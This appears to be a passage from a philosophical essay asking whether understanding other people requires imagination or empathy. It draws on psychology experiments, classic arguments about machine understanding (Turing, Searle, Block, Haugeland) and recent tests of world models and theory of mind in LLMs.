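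Having only the stranger's rating roughly halved the women's prediction errors, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's criticism of their personality. Knowing how a stranger had felt about the criticism helped them more than reading it did. In both experiments, participants wrongly expected the photograph or the written criticism to be more useful.

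The dealer uses the same method when he predicts the widower's reaction from other people's. Gilbert thinks the method works because people are very similar. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he guesses that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. According to the article, the method does badly where reactions vary widely, as with favourite numbers. Reactions to a dead wife's belongings probably vary widely too. A dealer would have expected an easy purchase if he had asked only the widower's brother, who kept nothing of his own wife's. A stranger's rating also doesn't explain why people react as they do.

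If people are as similar as Gilbert thinks, a person's own mind should be a good model of other minds, as simulation theory holds. An experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), which Eyal and colleagues describe, gives this some support. Participants guessed how someone had felt about emotionally powerful pictures. Some watched a video of the person's face, while others saw the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, perhaps because they could use their own reactions as a guide. But they didn't have to imagine the situation, because they had the real pictures in front of them. Perspective-taking may go wrong because people imagine the situation badly, even when their reactions to the real situation would be a good guide.

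### The double empathy problem

If people understand others by using their own minds as models, they should do worse with people whose minds differ more from theirs. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton applied a similar idea to autism. Psychologists had usually attributed failures of understanding between autistic and non-autistic people to a lack of empathy in the autistic person. Milton argued that when two people experience the world very differently, each has trouble understanding the other. He called this a "double empathy problem", and *The social self* quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors".

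Cheang and colleagues describe an experiment in which autistic and non-autistic people animated triangles to show actions such as coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers were better at interpreting animations made by non-autistic people than those made by autistic people, while autistic viewers did equally well with both.

In their own experiment, Cheang and colleagues analysed data from 81 members of the public who watched people speak, without knowing that some of the speakers were autistic. The viewers tracked happiness less accurately in autistic speakers (an average correlation of 0.78) than in non-autistic speakers (0.87). The gap was smaller for sadness, and there was no reliable gap for anger or fear. Viewers also reported stronger bodily feelings when watching the autistic speakers, especially for anger and fear, so stronger feelings did not go with more accurate tracking.

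The videos featured only two autistic and two non-autistic speakers, so the gap may be due to these four people. The researchers had also expected viewers with more autistic traits to do relatively better with autistic speakers, but these viewers did not.

The best-known evidence for Milton's idea comes from a version of the game of telephone with 72 participants. Catherine Crompton and colleagues told a story to the first person in a chain, who retold it to the second, and so on. Chains of only autistic people kept as many details as chains of only non-autistic people. Chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost details faster.

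Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. They used chains of six people and a factual passage as well as the fictional story. This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The results for the fictional story were about 8 times more likely if chain type made no difference than if it did, and the results for the factual passage were 125 times more likely. As before, autistic chains did about as well as non-autistic ones overall, but they lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster. People in non-autistic chains reported better rapport than those in mixed chains.

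The researchers suggest that differences in age, gender and background among the larger study's participants may have hidden an effect of autism. Younger autistic participants may also have been working hard to fit in with non-autistic partners. Still, the larger study is better evidence than the smaller one, and it counts against the claim that autistic and non-autistic people generally communicate badly with each other. It is weaker evidence about empathy, because a person can retell a story accurately without knowing how the teller feels.

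### Predictions and reasons

Defenders of re-enactment can object that most of these experiments test people's predictions, not whether they understand one another's reasons. A husband may correctly predict that his wife would like a year in Paris without knowing that she wants to get away from his mother. Another husband may know why his wife wants to go but choose 6 on the scale where she chose 7, so his answer won't count as exactly right.

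This defence is reasonable but limited. Someone who grasps another person's reasons should be able to predict what that person will do in new cases, so if imagination helps people grasp reasons, it should eventually improve some of their predictions. A better experiment would let all the participants interview the widower for ten minutes. Half would then imagine his position while the others reviewed their notes. Both groups would predict what he would do in situations nobody had mentioned, and explain why. Eyal and colleagues' participants either asked or imagined, so the study did not test the two together.

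Defenders can also reply that understanding people's answers takes imagination, as Heal could say about Ratcliffe's therapist. On this view, asking works so well because it gives the imagination better material.

That may be true, but the experiments provide no evidence for it. A woman whose partner tells her he would "quite like" a year in Paris can probably choose a number on the scale just from knowing how he talks. And if understanding any sentence counts as imagining a point of view, no experiment on people who can talk could show that imagination is unnecessary. Under that definition, the claim would also no longer give the neighbour a reason to sit down and imagine the widower's evening.

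The evidence counts most strongly against the claim that people need imagination to find out what others think, want or will enjoy. Asking them often works better, and so does asking someone who has had the same experience, at least where people react alike. The claim remains more plausible for working out the reasons of people who cannot or will not explain themselves, such as Louis XIV, or the widower on a day when he won't come to the door, but none of the experiments tested this.

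The constitutive claim, that imagining a person's point of view is part of what it is to understand them, is compatible with such imagining often making predictions slightly worse. Bailey could accept this too, since humane understanding is about seeing that an emotion makes sense, not about guessing how strong it is.

The experiments also don't show whether people need imagination to learn to understand others in the first place. The participants who did well by asking their partners were adults who had been imagining other people's thoughts since childhood. They may have needed that practice to know what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

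## Functionalist accounts and three objections to them

The couples who learned most about each other did so by asking, but they could all imagine and feel too, because they were people. Functionalists want an account of understanding that applies to any system, and they can take two quite different positions on imagination and empathy.

On the replacement view, understanding people does not require imagination or empathy. Humans may rely on them, but some other mechanism could produce the same understanding. The improved dealer's vast stock of cases and rules would be an example.

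On the role view, understanding people does take imagination and empathy, but both are defined by the job they do. Someone who imagines the widower's evening has states that stand for his situation and not their own. These states feed into their ordinary reasoning and reactions without making them act as if the evening were happening to them. Anything with states that work like this is imagining, whether it has neurons or silicon chips.

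People often shift from one view to the other. For example, someone points out that an LLM gave a bereaved man good advice, and a critic replies that it felt nothing for him. The first person answers that feelings are only functional states, so a machine can have them. But the good advice doesn't show that this machine has them, because it may have produced the advice in some other way, as the replacement view allows.

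Evidence for one view can even count against the other. A system that understood people well without anything in it that worked like imagination or empathy would support the replacement view and refute the role view's claim that understanding requires them. To show that a machine imagines, researchers would have to find the right states inside it. A machine could have these states and still be bad at understanding people, just as the neighbour can imagine the widower's position and get it wrong.

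The human cases are mixed. The autistic pupil who asks the widower what he minds, and writes down the answer, gives some support to the replacement view. The people who feel no physical pain, but seem to understand it through emotional pain, fit the role view better, because they substitute one feeling for another instead of doing without feeling.

### Turing's reply to Jefferson

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He added that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused, though it could easily signal grief artificially. Goncalves (2020) traces Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, partly to a controversy with Jefferson. In the game, an interrogator questions a machine and a person without seeing them and tries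 to tell which is which.

Turing (1950) replied that Jefferson's standard, taken strictly, rules out too much, because we could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing also compared his test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He imagined examining a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical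 one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance", a phrase that would suit a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

The remark about winter depends on knowing what people like others to say about them, so a machine that kept answering like this would have some grasp of a human concern, but it would not have shown that it had ever felt flattered. The example therefore supports the replacement view more than the role view. Turing accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think we had to solve it before answering his question.

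His point about the polite convention is weaker. We believe other people have feelings partly because they talk well, but also because they have bodies and brains like ours and cried before they could speak. With a machine that learned to talk from human writing, the talk is our only evidence. Jefferson could concede that it understands sonnets fairly well and still doubt that it feels grief.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

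In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), the philosopher Aaron Sloman describes understanding as a cluster of capabilities, some of which people, animals and machines share. He thought it was pointless to look for a single thing that real understanding requires. A filing cabinet contains information but has none of these capabilities. Even a simple computer can use symbols to pick out places in its own memory, compare symbols and follow conditional instructions. More advanced systems can also detect that two stored descriptions conflict and determine which to reject.

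Sloman thought that good behaviour was not enough, because we can't rely on a machine in untested situations unless we know how it produces its behaviour. He also thought that most programs lacked a major part of human understanding, because people care about what they understand. A machine could care about information only if it had parts that create goals, compare them and revise them with experience. Without these, it might understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but Sloman would not trust it to mind children. This applies the role view to caring, since a suitable design would give the machine the desires it needs.

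More recent philosophers have tried to identify the abilities that make up understanding. Hills lists six for understanding why something is so. Someone who understands why the widower refused can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer that he will probably refuse from the fact that the piano was his wife's, and work back from the refusal to the reason. They can also do both in similar cases. They might predict that he will keep her annotated sheet music but sell the lawnmower, and look for another reason if he won't sell the lawnmower either. Hills adds that they must believe the explanation.

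Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can alter in small ways to produce new representations that support useful inferences or actions. How useful these must be depends on the context. Someone who understands the widower can change one detail in their representation of him, such as who used to play the piano, and see what else would change.

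Neither account mentions imagination or feeling, so if either account is right, imagination is not part of what understanding is. Bailey could reply that they describe a different sort of understanding from hers. Neither account shows that anyone has these abilities without imagination. The neighbour, for example, may be able to alter her representation of the widower only by imagining him differently.

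Hills's requirement of belief is a problem for LLMs because it isn't clear that they believe anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether LLMs have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They find strong evidence that LLMs represent the world.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they edited this activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the model itself was using the information that the probe extracted.

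The evidence about action is less clear. A small change in the wording of a request can alter an LLM's behaviour considerably, so it is hard to credit the LLM with a steady goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent, one of which wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, the LLM might have a single goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user. Coding agents, which are LLMs that write and test software over many steps, make plans and revise them when something fails. However, users set their goals, and an agent that starts each session afresh forms no lasting beliefs, although some products now keep notes between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. If LLMs have representations but no beliefs, they might understand the widower's refusal by Wilkenfeld's definition, but not by Hills's.

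### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding. *Machine Understanding and Data Abstraction in Searle's Chinese Room* (Rapaport, 1985) describes his thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with English instructions for responding to written Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he matches the characters against the instructions to find out which characters to pass back. His answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the same instructions as a program does only what he does. Searle concludes that handling symbols according to their shapes does not give them any meaning.

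Suppose the questions are about the widower. Searle may have a vivid imagination and griefs of his own, but they don't affect the answers, because he doesn't know that anyone has died. He could pass a sensitive remark about the piano out of the room while thinking about something unrelated.

The usual reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. The philosopher John Haugeland, although a critic of traditional AI, made this reply in a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. Searle plays the processor, which carries out the rules. People hoped that the whole system, including the rules and a large store of everyday knowledge, would understand Chinese, but nobody suggested that the processor would. Similarly, no single neuron in the neighbour's head understands the widower.

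Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and the store of knowledge, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists can respond that his head would now contain two systems. If someone asked him in English why the widower refused, he would say he had never heard of the man, but the same question in Chinese would get a reply explaining about the wife.

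Our intuition that nobody could acquire a second mind by memorizing a rulebook is probably a poor guide, because nobody could memorize such a rulebook. Sloman points out that a person carrying out millions of steps would get tired and bored and make mistakes. He thinks this supports one of Searle's claims, that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers.

The systems reply doesn't explain how symbols get their meaning. Sloman argues that they get it partly through causal links with the world, which can be indirect. He compares a program connected to cameras and mechanical arms with one that has only a screen and keyboard. The second program is like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen, and can think about the same world as everyone else. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about LLMs. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes what happens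 inside an LLM. Grief is linked to an LLM in a similar way, because bereaved people wrote much of the text it learned from. This may be enough for the LLM's word "grief" to refer to grief, even if the LLM doesn't know what grief is like.

Another objection is that simulated understanding may not be understanding, just as a simulated tornado makes nobody wet. Sloman notes that mental processes may instead be like calculation, since a detailed enough simulation of a calculation is a calculation. The difference matters a great deal to the role view, because a machine that closely copied the process of grieving for a friend would grieve if grief is like calculation, but would only have a model of grief if it is like a tornado. A defender of the replacement view needn't decide between these, because a good model may be all that explanation and prediction require. Weather forecasters, for example,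 understand storms quite well using computer simulations.

### The lookup table

Ned Block objected in 1981 that a system could say all the right things without being intelligent. He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them in a machine. Whatever the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. If it comforted the widower, any empathy would have come from the programmers, who imagined his position when they wrote the lines.

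Nobody could build this machine. Even if the interrogator had only ten things to choose from at each turn, a conversation in which he spoke eighty times would require more than 10^80 entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument doesn't depend on building it, only on the possibility of giving good answers without intelligence.

Sloman also discusses a huge lookup table, and objects that we couldn't rely on it to handle anything its programmer had not anticipated. That is true of any table people could make, but Block stipulates that his programmers have anticipated everything.

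Functionalists have a better reply. They never claimed that right answers were enough. They identify mental states partly by how these states affect one another, and Block's machine only looks up its answers in a table. It also fails Wilkenfeld's test. Countless entries mention the widower, but the machine has no representation of him that it could alter to see what would follow if the piano had been his mother's. Hills's list of abilities is more vulnerable to the objection, because the table could supply suitable words for all six, though she could still appeal to her requirement of belief. But functionalists who reply in this way can no longer treat good conversation as proof of understanding, and they also have to find out how the system produces it.

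Some critics think that LLMs resemble Block's machine because they have memorised so much text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe evidence that language models can do more than memorise. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 can make 2. At first the model had only memorised the answers, getting every training example right but doing badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too, and the researchers found that it had learned a general method, which amounts to moving round a circle. The Othello researchers also tested for memorisation, by leaving out of the training data all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model handled those games as well as the others.

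These tasks are well defined, and the evidence from them is mixed. Other researchers have found that the Othello model relies partly on a patchwork of narrow rules. This might not matter much for understanding people, because no single method gives all the right answers about grief, and a wise friend's knowledge of it may be a patchwork too. It matters more whether an LLM's rules work together properly in unfamiliar cases, such as that of the widower whose wife hated the piano.

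### What a computer has at stake

Haugeland agreed that the Chinese room fails, but he had a different objection. In a 1979 essay, he argued that computers can't understand ordinary language because they don't give a damn. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, quotes his examples.

In one of Haugeland's examples, a friend of his has a tame white rat that follows her around campus. A dog frightens it, and it runs so far up her trouser leg that any movement might crush it. Very sheepishly, she lets down her jeans and pulls it out, and passers-by applaud. German has several words for "sheepish", variously suggesting that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland says a translator can choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was.

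In another, a man named Ralph asks Lucifer why he got kicked out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours. When Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns, Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said in heaven. The joke is partly that he passes off an enormous betrayal as a small slip, as anyone who has felt guilty has been tempted to do.

Haugeland also retells a fable by Aesop in which a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake attacks his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes that they are even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. The farmer makes much the same mistake as a dealer who thinks a high enough price will settle the matter of the piano.

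Haugeland's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To understand these stories, one has to grasp why the events in them are embarrassing, shameful or unforgivable.
2. They are so because they damage or threaten someone's sense of who they are.
3. Only a being with a sense of self that can suffer such damage can grasp this.
4. Computers have no such sense of self.
5. So computers cannot understand these stories.

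The translation test no longer helps Haugeland much. A current LLM will very probably translate "sheepishly" with a word that means bashful, such as *verlegen*. It learned this from writers who had been embarrassed, much as people born blind learn about colour from people who see. Haugeland could say that the LLM is borrowing other people's sense of self and doesn't understand the story. But his original claim was more interesting, because he was predicting that computers would get something wrong.

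*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) makes two objections to a later version of the argument. The first is that Haugeland has not shown that a system must simulate what he calls ego involvement to understand it. This is the replacement view, which denies premise 3. The second is that even if simulation is necessary, a system could simulate ego involvement without having it, as an actor can play a humiliated man without feeling humiliated. Haugeland could answer that actors know humiliation from their own lives. The second objection differs from the role view, on which a complete enough simulation of having something at stake would amount to having it.

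Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, revives the argument and applies it to LLMs, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Lemelin argues that nothing can understand unless it cares and can take responsibility, and criticises "additive" theories of understanding in favour of "transformative" ones. Roughly, an additive theory treats caring as an extra component that engineers could install in a system that already understands. On a transformative theory, caring affects everything else the system does. For example, when a mother reads a list of symptoms because her child is ill, her worry affects which ones stand out to her from the start.

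If Lemelin is right, the replacement view fails, because understanding is not a separate task that an uncaring mechanism could take over. The role view may survive, since a functionalist could agree that caring shapes every part of understanding and describe caring as whatever steers attention, memory and inference in this way. The transformative account seems right about the mother. But an LLM that mentions the widower's wife and leaves out the leaking roof has also picked out what matters to him, though nobody has shown that anything matters to the LLM.

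### Caring about anything, or about what people care about

Haugeland came to think that minds in general depend on caring, and *Giving a Damn* (2016), a collection of essays on his work, takes its title from this idea. But the caring he describes in the 2006 interview differs from what his stories require. In the interview, giving a damn means caring whether theory and observation agree, and someone who didn't care couldn't be a scientist. Scientists sometimes also have to face giving up a whole theory. Haugeland thinks a being needs both kinds of responsibility to have thoughts that are about the world in their own right, without getting their meaning from someone else's.

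An astronomer who cared only about getting her astronomy right could meet this requirement and still be baffled that anyone minds letting down their jeans in public. According to the 1979 essay, she would need to know what it is to be embarrassed to understand that. So if computers care about nothing, the interview implies that their symbols have no meaning of their own. If they care about some things but can't feel shame, the essay implies only that they don't understand shame.

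The essay's requirement looks too strong if it means one must share the feeling in the story. A man with marked psychopathic traits may feel little guilt and still see exactly what Lucifer is doing, perhaps because he does it himself. But he has other things at stake, since he can be humiliated and can lose what he wants.

A more modest requirement would be that one must have something to lose, from which one can work out what other losses are like. The man who feels no pain could use his memory of desperate frustration to work out what his friend's bad back is like. This seems to me the most plausible version of Haugeland's view. However, the evidence for it comes entirely from people, who all have a great deal to lose, so it can't show that a being with nothing to lose would fail to understand people.

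A coding agent that keeps revising its program until the tests pass behaves somewhat as if it cared whether theory and observation agree. Haugeland would not have accepted this as caring. He thought taking responsibility includes deciding what one ought to do, regardless of one's instructions, and he was confident that computational machines can't do that. But even if the agent did care about its tests, it might be no closer to understanding the woman with the rat. A machine built with needs of its own might be no closer either, since it wouldn't learn why people care about their dignity by caring about its battery.

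### Reading minds without consciousness

Embarrassment and guilt are also experiences, so perhaps computers fail to understand them because computers aren't conscious. Philosophers discuss this using zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. In *Is Phenomenal Consciousness Necessary for Mindreading?*, Rusu (2024) asks whether zombies and LLMs could have theory of mind.

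If theory theory is correct, beings without experiences could understand people, because applying a theory doesn't require experiences. If simulation theory is correct, understanding people would be harder for them. Rusu concludes that a zombie could simulate another person's reasoning but not their feelings, because it has no feelings of its own to draw on. This is doubtful, because Rusu also describes the simplest kind of simulation, in which we resonate with another person's basic emotions, as automatic and unconscious. If people do this unconsciously, it may not depend on experience.

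Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, whom Rusu discusses, think that zombies would understand other people. A zombie would have "schmenomenal" states, which have the same causes, effects and content as our feelings but don't feel like anything. A zombie twin of the neighbour would enter such a state when it considered the widower's position, and would then say that the dealer's offer was an insult. It would be right about him exactly as often as she is. According to Rusu, Zahavi holds that understanding others depends on experience of oneself, so a zombie could only imitate understanding.

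They disagree partly about what mindreading includes. The zombie twin can read minds by definition if mindreading only means attributing the right states to people and predicting what they will do. If it also means knowing what those states are like, the twin lacks that knowledge for every experience, as Mary in her black-and-white room lacks it for colour. The twin could tell the widower's friends that he dreads eight o'clock, but it wouldn't know what dread is like.

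Many functionalists deny that zombies are possible. On the role view, a state that did everything dread does would be dread, so the neighbour's twin would feel it too. A defender of the replacement view can leave this open, because on that view the twin doesn't need to feel dread to understand the widower.

Rusu treats zombies and LLMs together, but a zombie has everything that a person has apart from experience, including a body that tenses and states that work like fear and grief. An LLM may lack all of these as well as experience. If it misjudges the widower, the reason could be any of these differences and not a lack of consciousness. The zombie twin is as reliable as the neighbour only because it works in the same way, and we can't assume that an LLM works that way, even if it is conscious.

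## Whether machines can imagine another point of view

On the role view, a machine imagines if it has states that do the job imagination does in people. That job has several parts. A machine could do some of them without the others, and researchers can test for each separately. When the neighbour imagines the widower's evening, she represents a room she isn't in. She runs the scene forward, from the dealer naming a sum to the widower showing him out. She keeps the scene apart from what she believes, so she doesn't ring the dealer afterwards to complain about the offer she imagined. And she imagines it from the widower's position, leaving out what she knows and he doesn't.

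### Practising inside a world model

Dreamer, a program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed in several versions, represents absent situations and runs them forward. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes such as finding a diamond in a video game. Trying every action in the game itself would be slow, so Dreamer does much of its practice in a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It works roughly like this:

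1. Dreamer plays the game and records what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. It trains the world model on these recordings. The model turns what Dreamer saw into a compact state, a short summary in numbers, and learns to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and the action.
3. Starting from a state it has really been in, Dreamer imagines a sequence of events. A network called the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the actor picks again, for a fixed number of steps.
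4. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the sequence ends.
5. Dreamer adjusts the actor to favour actions that led to high imagined rewards.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the value of each imagined step:

V(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × C(t+1) + λ × V(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward at step t, and C(t+1) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state. V(t+1) is the value of the next step, which Dreamer calculates in the same way from the rest of the sequence. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The number λ determines how much Dreamer relies on the imagined sequence. If λ were 0, Dreamer would use the predicted reward for one step and the critic's estimate for everything after that. A typical value of λ is 0.95, so Dreamer relies mostly on the imagined sequence.

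If this practice is imagination, it doesn't involve predicting images. According to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version, Dreamer works only with the compact states, so it can run 2,500 imagined sequences at once on a single graphics chip.

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that the third version of Dreamer outperformed specialised programs across more than 150 tasks without any change to its settings. They believe it was the first program to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch, without examples of human play. However, Scientific American (2025) reports that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, which takes an expert human player 20 to 30 minutes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and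 Lillicrap report that Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded data and practising inside its world model. Its skill can't have come from trial and error in the game itself, so the imagined practice must have contributed to it.

Dreamer also keeps what it imagines apart from what it has learned about the world, in at least one respect. The second version holds its world model fixed while the actor practises, so imagined events can't alter the model's predictions. But the actor responds to an imagined state just as it would to a real one. The only reason its actions during practice don't affect the game is that the program sends them to the world model instead.

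However, Dreamer imagines only what would happen to itself. It could learn that a certain creature attacks anyone who comes close, much as the dealer learned that bereaved people refuse to sell. It could do this without representing what the creature sees or wants.

### An umbrella made from two letters

Engineers don't usually build a separate world model into an LLM. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) tested whether LLMs can nevertheless represent and change an object that isn't there. They adapted a 1989 task by the psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. In one example, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. Many psychologists thought people could do this only by forming a mental picture.

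McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original puzzles and wrote 48 new ones, which the LLMs could not have seen in training. One hundred people each heard 15 puzzles and answered without drawing anything. The researchers and a separate group of people then rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched a picture of the intended shape.

| Who did the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
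| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales say the top four LLMs all beat people. The result for o3 is doubtful, because its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for multiple comparisons. The p-values for the other three are well below it. The comparison also somewhat favours the LLMs, since the best ones could write long notes before answering, while people had to keep everything in their heads.

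These notes mattered a great deal, since GPT-5 scored only 2.04 when the researchers restricted its reasoning to a minimum. Requiring o3 to generate and use an image at each step, however, lowered its score to 2.77. This suggests that the LLMs solve the puzzles through descriptions, for example by noting that the curved side of the D now faces up. The evidence isn't conclusive, because image generators are bad at combining parts correctly, and a wrong picture would mislead even a solver that can use images. McCarty and Morales also consider that training on images may have given some LLMs visual knowledge stored in a language-like form, or that LLMs may form something like pictures after all.

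People may not need mental images for the task either. Those who reported more vivid imagery did no better, and the only one of the hundred participants who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score. McCarty and Morales suggest that the task may depend on keeping track of where things are relative to one another, which people and machines could do in more than one way.

The experiment is good evidence that some LLMs can represent an absent object, change it in several steps and recognise something new in the result. It doesn't show that they do more than suppose, since an LLM could work out that the result is an umbrella by reasoning about curves and lines. The puzzles also don't test whether LLMs can imagine another point of view, because nobody in them has one.

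### Sally's sandwich and the transparent bag

Psychologists use false-belief tests, like the one about Vicki's violin, to find out whether someone can keep another person's beliefs apart from their own. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the best-known version. Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. Test-takers then have to say where Sally will look for it. Someone who answers "under the couch" has attributed their own knowledge to Sally.

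Hu and colleagues review a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Other researchers found that GPT-4 did as well as adults or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

But small changes to a story can make LLMs fail. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Several LLMs predicted this correctly, but when researchers made the bag transparent, the LLMs still predicted that she would believe the label. People also make more mistakes when the stories are changed like this, but not as many as the LLMs did.

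Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about these results partly because some ask whether an LLM gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it arrives at them by the same computation. In their analogy, a program that looks up every product in a stored table may give the same answers as a person who multiplies, but it hasn't learned to multiply. Successes on standard tests mostly show that the answers match. Critics who alter the tests are usually trying to show that LLMs compute their answers differently from people.

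An LLM can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, an LLM might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Developers may also train a commercial LLM on the stories it got wrong, so that it passes next time without a better method. An LLM might fail a test because it doesn't infer that a person can see popcorn through a transparent bag. That is a mistake about transparency, and it may have nothing to do with how the LLM handles other people's beliefs.

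Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computation. This is right if the aim is to find out whether LLMs think about people as people do. But an LLM could understand people without using the human method, just as a pocket calculator multiplies without using the method children learn at school. The replacement view requires some general method, so that the LLM can handle a transparent bag without having encountered one before.

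### Predicting an action and explaining it

A group at Yale University looked for any general method, whether or not people use it. An LLM with a working model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should be able to predict what someone will do from what they believe and want, and infer what they believe or want from what they do. It should still be able to do both when the subject of the story changes.

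*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first scenario, a man who wants fruit is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what the containers held, what the man believed they held and which fruits he liked, then asked which container he would open, covering all 243 combinations. Normally he should open the box, because it is closer. He should walk to the basket only if he believes the box contains nothing but a fruit he dislikes.

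In a draft of the paper, Muchovej and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers matched a set of rules for rational action 87% of the time. They matched a cruder rule, that the man always opens the box, only 74% of the time, so they depended partly on what he believed and wanted.

The other scenario has the same structure but is set at a film festival, where waiting replaces walking. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. GPT-4o's agreement with the rules fell to 60%. Its answers in one scenario also poorly predicted its answers in the other, with a correlation of 0.78 when it inferred beliefs, 0.48 when it predicted actions and only 0.18 when it inferred desires. The low correlation for desires is some evidence against GPT-4o understanding people's concerns, which depend so much on what they want.

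The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that action. It did 56 to 78% of the time with fruit and 81 to 89% with films, depending on what it had to infer. These figures are less impressive than they look, because there were only two possible actions and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to each.

A stricter check used Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a desire, given an action, depends on how likely the desire was beforehand and how likely it makes the action. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that the man will walk past a box of apples only if he dislikes apples. If it is then told that he walked past one, it should infer that he dislikes them. In the fruit scenario, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no positive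 correlation between GPT-4o's actual inferences and those its predictions implied. With films, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

The Yale group concludes that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a single model of how minds work. The evidence is fairly strong for this one LLM, although the two papers amount to one study because they use the same scenarios and the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rules, not with people. Many people would walk fifty steps for an orange but wouldn't wait an hour and a half for a romance, so they might not be perfectly consistent either.

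The wording of the questions may also have caused some of the trouble. In the 2025 paper's prompts, the researchers asked which container John "would" take fruit from, but which screening Alex "should" go to. GPT-4o also had information about which films were really showing, so it might reasonably have answered that Alex should go to the one he would enjoy, whatever he believed. This wording could explain part of the difference between the scenarios if the later study kept it, but it can't explain why GPT-4o was inconsistent about the fruit.

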